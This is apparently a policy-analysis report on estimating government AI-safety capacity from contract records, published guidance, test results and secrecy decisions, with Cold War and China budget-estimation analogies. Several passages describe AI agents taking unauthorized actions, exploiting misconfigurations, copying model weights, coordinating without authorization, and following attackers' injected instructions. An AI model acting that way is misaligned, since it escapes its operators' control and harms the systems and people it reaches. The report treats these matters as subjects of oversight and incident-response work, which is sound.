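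Analysts can reduce this problem by tracking a task, such as testing models for hacking ability, instead of a unit's name. They should also mark October 2026 as a break in any series based on NSA's organization. For example, the mathematicians' notice places the AI center in the "Cybersecurity Directorate", a label that may soon disappear from new notices even if the recruiting continues.

If NSA ever discloses a staff figure for the center, the most useful additional figure would be the number of people who transferred in. For example, a center that had 40 people, gained 25 from other NSA offices and lost five would report 60, a 50% increase with no new hires. Whether that added any capacity would depend on what the 25 were doing before.

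## What do contract records show, and what do they leave out?

Governments buy much of their AI work from companies, and those purchases can appear in public records even where staff numbers are secret. Contract records are useful for identifying suppliers and estimating when buying began. They are a poor guide to how much work a government is doing, because they omit classified contracts and because the best-known figure for a contract is often a maximum, and actual spending may be far lower.

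### One American agreement, from announcement to database

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) listed a $200 million agreement with OpenAI to develop prototypes of advanced AI for combat and office work. It was an "other transaction agreement", which lets agencies skip many of the usual purchasing rules, mainly to attract companies that don't normally sell to the government. According to the notice, the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 when it made the award.

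The $200 million is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon can spend under the agreement. A high ceiling lets officials add work later without negotiating a new deal, but it doesn't commit them to buying anything.

An ordinary contract would next go into the Federal Procurement Data System, which supplies data to the public site USAspending.gov. Subpart 4.6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation usually gives the contracting officer three business days to file the report. The regulation doesn't count other transaction agreements as "contract actions", so this requirement doesn't cover them. The Pentagon reported the OpenAI agreement anyway, and HigherGov, a commercial website that copies federal contract data, has a page on it.

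A civilian agency's contract generally appears on USAspending.gov within five days, according to the site's *About the Data* (2025). *PGI 204.6*, the Pentagon's instructions to its contracting officers, keeps each defense contract report from the public for 90 days after signing, "to minimize risk to military operations". A search in early December 2026 would therefore find no defense contracts signed after early September, when NSA was starting to reorganize.

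The OpenAI record also doesn't match the announcement. HigherGov shows a potential value of $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the announced $200 million. The Pentagon instructs contracting officers to enter a contract's total potential value, including unused options, so an ordinary $200 million contract should appear at its full value. The record lists the work in Las Vegas, but the description on the same page places most of it in the Washington area.

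### $800 million or $8 million

In July 2025 the Pentagon made similar agreements with Google, Anthropic and xAI. The table shows these awards and a smaller one from Cyber Command to OpenAI. Its data come from HigherGov's copies of the records.

| Recipient | Awarded | Announced value | Obligated | Record last changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million | March 2026 |
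| Google | July 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million | August 2025 |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million | August 2025 |
| AIQ Phase LLC, apparently xAI | July 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million | August 2025 |
| OpenAI, from Cyber Command | October 2025 | — | $3.5 million | October 2025 |

The four large agreements have a combined ceiling of $800 million, but the Pentagon obligated only $8 million, or 1%, when it awarded them. That ceiling is 80 times CAISI's $10 million appropriation, while the amount obligated is slightly less than the appropriation.

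The $8 million is a minimum, because three of the records date from August 2025 and would not show later payments. The OpenAI record is more recent, and as of June 2026 it still showed only $2.0 million obligated. When the Pentagon announced the deal, Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted its one-year schedule with other big technology contracts, which often run for many years and guarantee only a small part of their headline value. By June 2026 the OpenAI agreement looked much like those contracts, because the Pentagon had extended it by a year without obligating more money on the record.

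The Pentagon may also be paying OpenAI in ways the record doesn't show. In February 2026 they agreed to extend the use of OpenAI's models to classified military networks. If a separate classified order pays for that use, the order won't be in the database.

HigherGov's copy of the contract record shows the Cyber Command award committing more money than any of the $200 million agreements did at signing. The award attracted less attention, partly because the Pentagon's daily notices generally cover only awards of $7.5 million or more. Its description is "AI platform training", which could mean teaching staff to use a model or training the model itself. The service code, U012, is in the government's education and training category, so the description more likely refers to courses for staff. Nothing in the record indicates safety testing.

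A search for "xAI" could miss the company's agreement because HigherGov lists the recipient as AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. The agreement's number comes directly after those for Google and Anthropic, and its date, value and wording match theirs, so it is almost certainly xAI's. Compiling a list of suppliers therefore requires checking the names of subsidiaries as well as those of well-known companies.

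### What the databases omit

The Pentagon's reporting instructions exclude "contracts, agreements, or orders that are themselves classified". Government-wide rules also exclude any contract whose reporting would compromise national security. When a contract is reported, officials can still replace the supplier's name with a generic code if identifying the company could endanger the mission or the people involved.

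A contract missing from the database isn't necessarily classified, because intelligence agencies have also kept unclassified contracts out of it. Nearly two decades ago, a senior Pentagon purchasing official granted waivers to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and a counterintelligence agency that has since closed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intel Agencies to Withhold Contract Info from Public Database*. The official accepted that the records could reveal too much about the agencies' missions and budgets. The waivers did not cover NSA, and they may have lapsed.

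Purchases through large cloud contracts are visible in principle but hard to recognize. Through the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, for example, military offices buy computing by placing orders under umbrella contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Officials have to report the umbrella contracts and each unclassified order, and each order's record includes the umbrella contract's number. If an order includes access to another company's AI model, the record may name only the cloud provider and describe the purchase as cloud services. Analysts who add an umbrella contract's ceiling to the value of its orders would count the same money twice.

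Subcontracts are even harder to track because the main contractor reports them. It must report any subcontract worth $30,000 or more by the end of the following month, but agencies vary widely in how closely they check. *About the Data* warns that contractors have often reported the same subcontracts repeatedly, sometimes until the total exceeded the value of the main contract. The government added controls against this in March 2025, so older totals need more caution than recent ones. A small company that tests models for a large contractor could appear in the records several times or be missing from them.

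Grants are in a separate part of USAspending.gov, and the 90-day defense delay doesn't apply to them. The Pentagon has to report a research grant within two weeks. An analyst looking for defense-funded AI safety research at universities therefore needs to search both sets of records, and could find a new grant months before a contract signed on the same day.

Throughout the contract records, some descriptions consist of administrative codes and others contain no meaningful information. GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* makes 12 recommendations for improving the quality of procurement data, including one for the Defense Department.

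### The British route

Britain's ordinary rules can reveal more about a large contract. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, most public bodies have to publish notices on a central website called Find a Tender. If UK AISI signed a £6 million contract for testing software, it would normally have to publish the main details within 30 days of signing. Because the contract is worth more than £5 million, it would also have to publish a copy of the contract within 90 days, with sensitive passages removed.

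The Act lets public bodies withhold information or exempt whole contracts on national security grounds, so a GCHQ contract for an AI model could be as hard to find as an NSA one. The British rules therefore help most with civilian bodies such as UK AISI, whose budget is already public.

### What the American contract documents add

The Intercept had to file a freedom-of-information lawsuit to get a similar view of the Pentagon's agreements. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages obtained through the suit. They describe work that the one-line database descriptions don't mention. All four companies agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to help the Pentagon anticipate dangers from future models. They also agreed to join simulated crises and give briefings on how their models perform.

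Risk forecasting is close to safety work, but The Intercept reported no separate price for it. Even with a price, an analyst would have to decide whether the forecasting adds to the government's own capacity. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. Company forecasts could inform government testers but can't replace independent tests.

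Later versions of the agreements include more deliverables, meaning things the companies must supply, but the government redacted the descriptions. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 version, which could set strict controls on the model or very weak ones.

The word "testing" in a contract can mislead. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a disputed document, a version of OpenAI's agreement that includes "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines those models as ones designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". Some of the testing might therefore have measured how often a model refused an order, with the aim of making it refuse less, which is different from checking whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

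OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording on refusals. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon said the wording was not in any active contract with OpenAI. The February 27 version keeps the heading about testing, but the government redacted everything under it. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI owes the Pentagon some kind of testing, but not what the testing is for.

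### A study that totals federal AI contracts

In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) tried to measure the whole federal AI market. They searched contract descriptions in records compiled by Leadership Connect, a data company, for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They compared their latest batch of 1,743 contracts with the batches from their two earlier reports.

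| Contracts dated | Contracts | Obligated | Potential value | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

Potential value grew about twentyfold between the second and third batches, while obligations grew less than elevenfold. The third batch covers about 30 months and the second about 20, so monthly obligations rose sevenfold, from roughly $34 million to $240 million. That is still very fast, but much slower than the increase in potential value suggests.

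The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion of the latest potential value. Denford and colleagues describe this as 98.9% of federal AI "spend", although most of it is money that the department may never commit. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the department also accounts for most of the money obligated. All other agencies together had contracts with a potential value of about $1.1 billion. Even if they had obligated all of it, the Defense Department would still account for at least $6.1 billion of the $7.2 billion obligated, or about 85%.

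The contract counts are less reliable. The study counts 657 Defense Department contracts in its 2024 data, but the whole 2024 sample contains only 489. The 657 may include the 254 defense contracts from the first batch, which would leave 403 new ones. The latest defense count, 1,319, could also include earlier contracts, although the study presents it as part of the 1,743 contracts.

The study is more useful for identifying suppliers. A companion article by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the firms that dominate total contract value. Most suppliers have a much smaller share of the market, and 87% have only one or two contracts.

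None of this measures safety spending. The search counts a contract for drone navigation the same way as a contract for testing a model's hacking ability, and it has the usual weaknesses of keyword counts. The totals also leave out classified contracts, so the government may have committed more than $7.2 billion to AI.

### NSA's contract with Anthropic

NSA has a classified contract that gives it access to Anthropic's models. The public learned of it from officials, and the Pentagon's reporting rules would keep it out of the procurement database. A search there for Anthropic finds the company's $200 million agreement with the Pentagon's AI office, but that record doesn't mention NSA. An analyst could easily mistake this agreement for the NSA contract or assume it was Anthropic's only defense work.

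Public events were also a poor guide. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models on classified networks unless the contract banned domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred the government from using its services. A federal judge overturned that decision in August. An observer could reasonably have assumed that NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had no access to Anthropic's models.

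The contract's existence still doesn't show whether it adds to safety capacity, because it buys the use of a model through an account that intelligence analysts and safety testers could share. If NSA paid $10 million and testers accounted for 2% of the use, an accountant might assign $200,000 to testing, but that figure would leave out the testers' salaries and be a poor guide to the quality of their work.

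A list of deliverables would be more informative than the price. User accounts and technical support would suggest everyday use, while test reports or access to a version without its usual safeguards would suggest evaluation. The name of the office that placed the order would help too. But a contract that doesn't include testing would not rule out that NSA tests Anthropic's models, since its testers could get access through a voluntary agreement.

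UK AISI's Challenge Fund is much easier to categorize. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million program that offers up to £200,000 per project for research on topics such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said the fund would also support work on alignment and human oversight. Awarding the full £5 million would fund at least 25 projects.

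All £5 million of the British money can count as funding for safety and security research, because that is the program's stated purpose. The NSA contract might be worth more, but anywhere from none to all of it could count. The British money is still an imperfect measure of government capacity, because it pays outside researchers, who may produce useful methods without being available to test a new model when the government needs them.

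### Suppliers, dates and total effort

Contract records show that the Pentagon was buying prototypes from OpenAI by June 2025 and that Cyber Command was paying the company by October. Either may have started buying earlier under a classified contract. Contract records can also reveal a relationship that neither side has publicized, or help journalists find agreements to request in full. For the NSA and Anthropic, the public records give no start date.

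The government's total effort on AI safety would remain uncertain even if it published every contract. In IFP's cost model for CAISI, outside contracts, grants and computing make up about 15% of a testing center's cost, and most of the rest goes to staff and their running costs. A center that did all its testing with its own employees and computers might therefore sign almost no contracts for AI testing. A large contract could also involve very little safety work, for example if Congress funds the secret $9 billion chip request and few of the chips are used for safety.

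## Does published guidance or testing show how much capacity exists?

Published guidance shows that an agency has people who know a subject, but it shows very little about how many. Published test results are better evidence, because producing them requires a model to test and computers to run it on. Officials decide whether to release either kind of work. In 2026 they reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, although its $10 million budget did not change.

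### The NSA center's public guidance

NSA publishes much of its security advice as short "cybersecurity information sheets". The table lists eight about AI, starting with the one NSA (2024) called the center's first release. The list is not exhaustive. Country names stand for national cybersecurity agencies, and a dash means the information is unknown.

| Date | Title | Released with | In the center's name? |
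|---|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | CISA, FBI, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand | Yes |
| January 29, 2025 | *Content Credentials* | — | — |
| May 22, 2025 | *AI Data Security* | CISA, FBI, Australia, Britain, New Zealand | Yes |
| December 3, 2025 | *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | CISA, Australia, others | No, NSA's only |
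| March 13, 2026 | *AI ML Supply Chain Risks and Mitigations* | Allied agencies | — |
| April 30, 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | CISA, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand | No, NSA's only |
| May 20, 2026 | *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* | None | Yes |
| October 2026 | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* | CAISI, CISA | Yes |

NSA clearly credited the center with only four of the eight sheets. NSA's news archive presents the December 2025 sheet, on AI in the computers that run factories and power plants, as a release the agency was joining. NSA (2026) described the sheet on AI agents the same way and named the Australian agency first. The center's staff may have written NSA's part of both, but an analyst who credits the center with all eight could be counting other people's work.

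Three of the sheets appeared within ten weeks in the spring of 2026, but the timing may reflect something other than growth at the center. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes the March sheet as joint, and the April sheet was also joint, so other agencies may have set the timing of both. The third concerns MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, so NSA could not have written about its flaws much earlier.

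The public list also gives only a minimum count of NSA's guidance, because NSA restricts some documents to people with a Defense Department access card. It names five of these restricted documents, none of them about AI, and says there are others. Three of the 15 public documents that NSA lists from mid-January to mid-July 2026 are about AI. That share doesn't show what fraction of NSA's security staff work on AI, because a warning about routers and a guide to AI agents may take very different amounts of work.

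### Two documents, read closely

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is an 11-page guide for organizations that run AI systems built by others. NSA and its partners recommend encrypting a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), requiring two people to approve access to the weights, and inspecting an imported model in an isolated area before using it. Most of these measures are ordinary computer security applied to AI.

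The agencies present the guide as an expansion of two parts of *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which British, American and other agencies released in November 2023. The guide cites 19 works, 11 of them from government bodies. The only one by NSA alone is a 2021 paper on network security that isn't specific to AI.

The guide reports no original tests. The agencies recommend attacking a model on purpose ("adversarial testing") whenever someone modifies it, but they supply no test, pass mark or example of a model that failed. They refer readers to a Georgetown University article and an academic paper subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" for guidance on hiring outsiders to attack a system. A small team that knew security and the published research well could have written the guide without running a model.

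NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October sheet by CAISI, the NSA center and CISA, is more original. It covers control incidents, in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The agencies exclude cases in which an attacker gives an agent hidden instructions, because the agent is then following instructions, though not its operator's. They also distinguish control incidents, which are defined by their source (an AI system), from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which are defined by their target (a computer system or its information). An event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative.

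The advice relies heavily on existing work. The first of the ten practices contains ten technical controls, and nine of them cite NIST's general cybersecurity framework or its guide to incident response. The exception is a recommendation to tell agents clearly what their task is and what they may not do. Some of the nine still required knowledge of how agents behave. For instance, the agencies recommend limiting communication between agents to prevent "unauthorized coordination", and watching for ways an agent could copy a model's weights.

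None of the ten controls comes with a test result. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That warning could be based on classified tests at NSA, unpublished tests at CAISI or public news reports. The agencies also leave a system for scoring incident severity to future work, so at least one method that developers would need was unfinished in October.

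The best public evidence of the center's own technical skill is NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a sheet the center issued without partners. It identifies gaps in the protocol's specification. For example, the protocol does not tie a session to a user's identity or require access tokens, the digital passes that let a program in, to expire. After a user approves a server, the server can often change what it does without new approval. Finding such gaps takes expertise, but the specification is public and the work needs very little computing.

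The center drew on other people's work for demonstrations, such as an attack in which researchers used a malicious server to extract a user's WhatsApp messages. NSA also refers to "observed security concerns and patterns from real-world deployments" but doesn't make clear whether its own staff observed them.

This output might have required very few people. If two people spent three months on each of the eight sheets, the total would be four person-years of work. Spread over the 30 months from April 2024 to October 2026, that is 1.6 full-time staff, or fewer if partner agencies wrote some of the text. A center of 200 people could also have published the same eight sheets if the rest of its staff did classified work or advised companies privately.

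### Why counting joint documents inflates the total

Seven agencies signed the April 2024 guide, six the May 2025 sheet, six the April 2026 sheet and three the October 2026 one. Adding up each agency's publications would give 22, although there are only four documents. The same documents would also raise both the British and American totals, which could make the two countries look more alike than they are.

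Dividing each document equally among its agencies would correct the total, but the split would be arbitrary. NSA would get one-seventh of the first document, one-sixth of each of the next two and one-third of the last, or about 0.8 of a document, though it may have written nearly all of one and only approved another. NSA (2025) listed six agencies as "co-sealing" the May 2025 sheet, but the term doesn't specify which agency wrote what.

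Duplicate announcements cause a second error, because a program that collected titles and dates from both NSA and CISA could count one document as two. CISA (2026) announced the guidance on AI agents on May 1, a day after NSA, under a slightly different title and with its own name first. CISA's *AI Data Security*, a catalog page for the 2025 sheet, also lists CISA first. Serial numbers are more reliable for sheets that NSA issued. The April 2024 guide's number, PP-24-1538, also appears on the copy hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

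### What civilian tests and tools prove

CAISI and UK AISI have published test results, which the NSA center's sheets do not include. In November 2024, the two institutes released results from a joint test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the model's release, they tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. The results show that the institutes had early access to the model and staff who could design tests in several fields.

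CAISI has also tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In the letter to the White House about CAISI's publications, Senator Budd (2026) cited two of these evaluations, from September 30, 2025 and May 1, 2026. In the first, CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents running on leading American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so these evaluations are evidence of CAISI's skills but not of special access.

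In May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, free software for building and running model evaluations. Outsiders can read its code, which is better evidence of programming skill than a claim on a website. The public record of changes to the code also shows who contributed and when. An analyst could use that record to estimate the minimum number of programmers at the institute, after excluding outside contributors.

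| Output | Skills it proves | Access it proves | Computing it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short guidance | Knowledge of the field and its literature | None | None |
| Analysis of a public specification | Finding flaws in a design | None | Almost none |
| Test of a downloadable model | Designing and running tests | None | Enough to run the model, owned or rented |
| Test of a model before release | Designing and running tests | Cooperation from the developer | Possibly little, if the developer runs the model |
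| Evaluation software | Programming | None | Little |

Some tests need far more computing than others. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 short tasks ten times each, using 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The test would use 2 billion tokens and cost $20,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. A test with 100 long hacking tasks, ten attempts at each and 100 million tokens per attempt would cost $1 million at the same price, roughly a year's computing for a $15 million CAISI under IFP's formula. Outsiders can therefore estimate a minimum for computing from a report that gives the number of tasks, attempts and tokens, but not from scores alone.

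Even a detailed report leaves the number of staff uncertain. Contractors may have written some of the tests, and staff borrowed from another agency may have run them. A team that has built a good set of tests can also reuse it on the next model, so two reports a year may take far less than twice the effort of one.

### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put classified tests of models' hacking abilities under the NSA's direction. In the text the White House published, he gave the Treasury secretary, the NSA director and CISA's director 60 days to develop the tests and set how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

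NIST is to be consulted on the design of the process. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Pentagon representatives. The order does not name NIST in that group. The government's main civilian testers could therefore help design the process but have no formal part in its most important decision.

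The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered. They could then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. Because participation is voluntary, it shows which developers cooperate. A lack of published cases could mean that few developers have joined or that officials are keeping the cases secret.

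*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July 9 briefing from the Congressional Research Service, points out that the order relies on existing appropriations. The service's analysts found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as developing the benchmarks, or which organization should do what. Treasury, for example, had not specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities that the order required it to set up within 30 days. The only cost the order assigns to a particular department is that of publishing the order itself, which the Department of War must pay.

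The confusion over roles makes capacity harder to count. The order lists Treasury first among the three bodies responsible for the benchmarking process, while the Congressional Research Service treats NSA as the lead agency. Any of the three could supply the testers, hire a contractor or borrow staff from elsewhere. An analyst who assumed that NSA had gained a testing team in August 2026 would be guessing that the team exists and that NSA employs it.

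Three days after the order, Trump issued the related National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the government's national security bodies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. It also requires the AI systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable.

Unlike the order, the memorandum names the NSA center and assigns it a task. The NSA director, acting through the center, is to join the defense and energy secretaries and the director of national intelligence in working with companies to improve the security of data centers and advanced AI technology. This could include joint testing and research. The center therefore has a wider public mandate than it had in May, but that doesn't show whether its staff also grew. NSA's reorganization, which Matishak reported in September, makes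 any later change in the center's size harder to trace.

### How CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that the White House was reining in CAISI as national security concerns grew. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, described this as a request that CAISI stop publishing reports on its model assessments. CAISI had released its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model less than six weeks before the Journal's report.

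Budd wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser on June 26. He supported a role for NSA and praised its expertise, but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible", to allow publication. He also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. The order's text is less clear, because it calls for sharing "as appropriate" without specifying who decides.

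In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press article carried by ABC News. By then OpenAI, which had earlier agreed to let the center test its models, had called for more money and support for the center. When the article appeared on November 8, the center still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was its acting director. Two former officials gave the account of staff reporting informally to the White House, and they spoke anonymously to protect people still working at the center.

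The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Anyone can check that the evaluations stopped appearing, and members of Congress noticed. The account of an instruction to stop comes from press reports, and the account of the new reporting line comes from two unnamed sources. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, and instead replied with a statement about Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a risk report he had commissioned from his science advisers.

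CAISI continued to publish guidance, including the October sheet on control incidents. On November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop that had more than 400 participants. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy program made that announcement, so counting the report as CAISI's would overstate the center's output.

### The case for secrecy and the replies

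The administration has given only a general public reason for handling these tests in secret. Trump wrote in the order that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" that require agencies to act together. Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, gives the more specific reason that if foreign governments or criminals could study the benchmark, they could work out which attack methods the US government can detect.

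Testers also have a technical reason to keep their questions private. Developers train models on public text, so a published test can end up in the training data, and a model may then score well because it has seen the answers. This doesn't require testers to withhold the scores.

Hickok mainly objects that nobody outside the system can check it. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Researchers and small companies cannot learn where the threshold is or whether NSA applies it consistently. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and courts or independent experts can review the records.

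She may overstate how much the order excludes auditors, because GAO doesn't need permission from an executive order to examine an agency's work. Her objection is stronger regarding public access, since classified records are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

Budd's objection is more practical. He argues that published findings help outside researchers and companies improve their own tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek warned American businesses about unsafe models. The security argument for secrecy is weakest for those reports. DeepSeek already knows its own models, and anyone else can download and test them, so secrecy protects at most CAISI's methods. The argument is much stronger for an unreleased American model that has just found a way into widely used software, because publishing the details could help attackers before anyone fixes the flaw.

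People also disagree about the White House's informal role. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, in which case the center might gain capacity and influence while outsiders had less reason to trust what it published.

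### Permission as well as capacity

For a body that tests models, the number of published evaluations depends on two things:

evaluations published = evaluations completed × share released

A count of publications measures a center's capacity only while the share of work it releases stays roughly constant. If a center completes 20 evaluations a year and releases a quarter of them, outsiders see five. If officials then stop releasing them, outsiders see none, whether the center still completes 20, doubles to 40 or stops testing.

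CAISI's year comes close to a natural experiment, because its published evaluations stopped while its appropriation stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because the Associated Press reported departures from the center, and two directors came and went. If the people who left ran the tests, evaluations might have stopped even though the remaining staff could still write guidance. The timing still suggests that the main cause was a lack of permission, since the halt directly followed the reported instruction.

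Without those reports, outsiders would have needed a long time to notice. The two DeepSeek evaluations that Budd cited appeared seven months apart. If a center publishes an evaluation every three months on average, at random intervals, it has a 14% chance of publishing nothing for six months even if nothing has changed. At an average of one a year, the chance is 61%, so a six-month gap would be almost no evidence of a change.

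Even before June, nothing guaranteed that test results would be published. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI may have completed evaluations in 2025 that only the government and the companies saw.

Published work reveals less about NSA's capacity than about CAISI's. CAISI's earlier reports show what it could do when it had permission to publish. None of the eight NSA sheets is an evaluation of a particular AI model, so they provide no earlier rate of testing to compare with the present one. A center could have published the same guidance whether it secretly tested 50 models a year or none.

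## Can the partial evidence be combined into an estimate?

An analyst can combine the partial evidence into an estimate of the NSA center's size, but the result depends almost entirely on guesses about how much NSA hides. Under plausible assumptions, the few public facts fit a center of three people or one of more than 400. Governments have estimated secret spending from far more evidence and still been badly wrong.

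### How the CIA priced the Soviet military

During the Cold War, CIA analysts did not rely on the Soviet Union's official defense budget. They counted what the Soviet military had and put a price on it:

estimated spending = number of items × price per item, added up over every kind of item

The items included ships, aircraft, missiles and soldiers. Satellite photographs helped with the counting, but they didn't show the insides of factories or the prices of equipment. For much of the equipment, analysts worked out what it would cost in dollars and converted the result into rubles.

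In May 1976 the CIA sharply raised its ruble estimates, according to Noren's chapter *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy* in the agency's own retrospective.

| | Estimate a year earlier | Estimate in May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet defense spending in 1970 | 29 billion rubles | 40–50 billion rubles |
| Soviet defense spending in 1975 | 34 billion rubles | 55–60 billion rubles |
| Annual growth | 3% | 4–5% |
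| Share of the Soviet economy | Under 8% | 11–13% |

The CIA attributed about 90% of the increase in its estimate of Soviet military spending to a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs. Its estimates of the size of Soviet forces and the cost of reproducing them in dollars hardly changed. The revision meant that military spending was a heavier burden on the Soviet economy than the CIA had thought. The Pentagon had already received advice in 1975 that the military's share of the economy was probably 10% to 20%, a wide range that turned out to be more accurate than the CIA's narrow one.

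Critics doubted that prices explained everything. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, an article about the revision, pointed out that the CIA had roughly doubled its total estimate and also doubled the share going to weapons and construction, from about 20% to 40%. Together, these changes would quadruple the estimated cost of weapons and construction. The CIA's explanation could still be right, though. If analysts had priced weapons far too low and everything else about right, correcting the error would also have raised both figures.

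The CIA then made a different mistake by continuing to report that Soviet defense spending was growing by 4% to 5% a year. In 1981 a study drawing on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to keep rising, but in 1983 the CIA announced that spending on new weapons had been flat since 1976. Noren recalls "a great deal of resistance" to the new figures from senior officials at the CIA and the Defense Department, while President Reagan was expanding the American military.

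An outsider could easily repeat this mistake with the NSA by assuming that its AI center must be growing because AI is becoming more important. The center's mandate grew in 2026, but the Soviet military also had ambitious programs under way when its weapons spending stopped growing.

### Five figures for China's military budget

Analysts of China usually start with the official budget and add military spending that the government lists elsewhere or doesn't publish. For 2024 the official figure was 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion at market exchange rates. Two research institutes that track military spending have recently estimated that the real total is 27% to 33% higher, which would be $295 billion to $309 billion. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) calculated $333 billion at market rates and $471 billion after adjusting for what the money buys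 in China. In 2023 a US senator put the total at about $700 billion, three times the official figure.

Fravel and colleagues blame the highest estimates on two errors. One is adding items to the Chinese total but not to the American one. For example, some analysts add China's coast guard and veterans' benefits, although the Pentagon's budget leaves out the American equivalents. When the three researchers included similar items for both countries, US spending rose from $825 billion to $1.2–1.3 trillion, and China's was 36–38% of that.

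The other error is using one price adjustment for everything. In 2017 a dollar traded for about 6.8 yuan. Across the whole Chinese economy, 4.2 yuan bought what a dollar bought in the United States, but matching a dollar's worth of machinery and equipment took 9.3 yuan. An analyst who applies the economy-wide rate of 4.2 to 9.3 billion yuan of equipment will value it at $2.2 billion, although similar equipment would cost $1 billion in the United States.

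Fravel and colleagues also checked the spending totals against military equipment they could count. China has fewer advanced aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than they would expect from a country spending $700 billion a year. The same check can't be applied to an AI testing center, which has no fleet to count. The researchers also left intelligence programs, including NSA's, out of both countries' totals, partly because those budgets are secret and, in their view, too hard to estimate.

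Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, favors higher figures for China and wants the US government to train economists to repeat the work once done on Soviet spending. More economists would probably help with China, where the hardest problems concern prices and definitions. Fravel and colleagues add $101 billion to the official budget for missing items, then another $138 billion by adjusting that total for prices.

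For the NSA center, by contrast, the number of employees is more uncertain than the cost per employee. IFP's figure of about $350,000 per employee could be wrong by a factor of two, which would be a serious error in a military budget. But outsiders can't count the employees, and their guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Bounds

A bound is a limit that the true number can't pass. Any known part of a total is a lower bound, and any larger total that contains it is an upper bound:

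known part ≤ true number ≤ known whole

Part of NSA's construction budget is public. NSA's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) requests $981.6 million, mostly for a building at Fort Meade and a codebreaking center in Texas. If Congress granted the full request, that amount is a solid lower bound on NSA's 2026 funding, but it is only about a fifteenth of the roughly $15 billion that NSA's 2013 share of the intelligence budget implies.

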